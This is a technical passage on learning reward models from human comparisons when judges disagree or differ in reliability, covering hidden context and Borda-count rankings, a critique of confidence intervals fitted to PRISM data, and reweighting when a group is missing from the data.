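Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't settle how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or income. They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a response beats an alternative, averaged over alternatives and hidden contexts.

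The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit each because they find this information slightly annoying, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant gives an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 units. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to leave it out. If low-income students are also under-represented, reweighting can correct their share of the data but can't recover how much they gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

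Their alternative is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so unlike a standard error, it doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows. They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, where some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The response explained 89% of the variance in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% for one trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that it mixed two standards, although the model was not given the standard each judge had used.

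### Judges who differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals for a narrower kind of disagreement. They assume that all judges share one reward function $r$ but follow it with different reliability. A judge with recorded characteristics $x$ prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

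$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(a) - r(b)]\big)$$

If the reward difference is 0.8, a judge with $s = 1$ prefers the better response 69% of the time, and a judge with $s = 2$ prefers it 83% of the time. A judge with $s = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $s$ tends to prefer the worse response.

The theory rests on several further assumptions:

- The reward is a linear function of a known embedding, and $s$ is a linear function of the judge's characteristics. One part of $s$ is fixed in advance, since otherwise doubling $s$ and halving $r$ would give the same predictions.
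- The comparisons are independent, and both the judges and the responses vary enough to estimate every coefficient.
- The estimates of $r$ and $s$ depend on each other only weakly, and training starts close to the true values.

Under these conditions, Liu, Lu and Sun prove that alternating between updates to $r$ and $s$ converges to the true coefficients as the data and training steps increase. In large samples the estimates are normally distributed, which gives a confidence interval for each reward. The information about the reward coefficients is

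$$I_{rr} - I_{rs} I_{ss}^{-1} I_{sr}$$

where the second term is the information lost by having to estimate $s$ as well. The resulting intervals are at least as wide as they would be if each judge's reliability were known. They also prove that choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound has an expected shortfall from the best candidate that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In simulations with five unknown coefficients, nominal 95% intervals for four rewards contained the true values between 91.7% and 94.3% of the time with 200 comparisons, and about 95% of the time with 600. The simulated judges followed the assumed model exactly.

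The application to real data is less convincing. Liu, Lu and Sun used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 judges, or about 28 per judge. Their formula treats these comparisons as independent instead of clustering them by judge. For judges aged 35 to 44, they report a reliability coefficient of 0.188 with an interval from 0.183 to 0.192. This seems too narrow even for independent comparisons. A comparison with reward difference $d$ provides at most $d^2/4$ units of information about the coefficient, so an interval this narrow would require typical differences above 4. The two example pairs of answers they print have reward differences of 0.02 and 1.55.

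Liu, Lu and Sun's intervals for the difference between two rewards can be much too wide and produce false ties. They add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that different language models wrote the answers. But both rewards depend on the same estimated coefficients, so the variance should be calculated from the difference between the embeddings, as it is for any linear reward head.

Assuming a shared reward also limits what the model can represent. Low-income students who want to hear about grants want something different from other students, but a model with a single reward and a reliability factor can only represent that difference as carelessness or contrariness. Similarly, a high estimate of $s$ may only mean that a group's tastes are close to the shared reward. If groups want different things, the reward has to depend on the group, or the developer has to decide how to weigh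 their preferences.

### Groups that are missing from the data

Reweighting becomes unreliable well before a group disappears from the sample. If only five of the 1,000 votes in the earlier example came from people who are not programmers, each of those votes would need a weight of 140, and the effective sample size would be about 10.

With no votes from non-programmers, their weight would be 0.7/0, which is undefined. The data would show only that A wins 70% of programmers' votes. A's win rate among target users would be 21% plus 0.7 times its unknown win rate among non-programmers, so it could be anywhere from 21% to 91%. More votes from programmers would not narrow this range. The developer would have to collect votes from non-programmers or make an assumption about them. Assuming that A wins between 40% and 60% of their votes, for example, would narrow the range to 49–63%.

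A hierarchical model can estimate a missing group's preferences by assuming that the group differs from the observed groups about as much as they differ from one another. This assumption is more plausible for a missing age band between two observed ones than for a missing country. Petrova and colleagues can reweight to the US and UK populations, but two countries provide very little evidence about how much preferences vary between countries.
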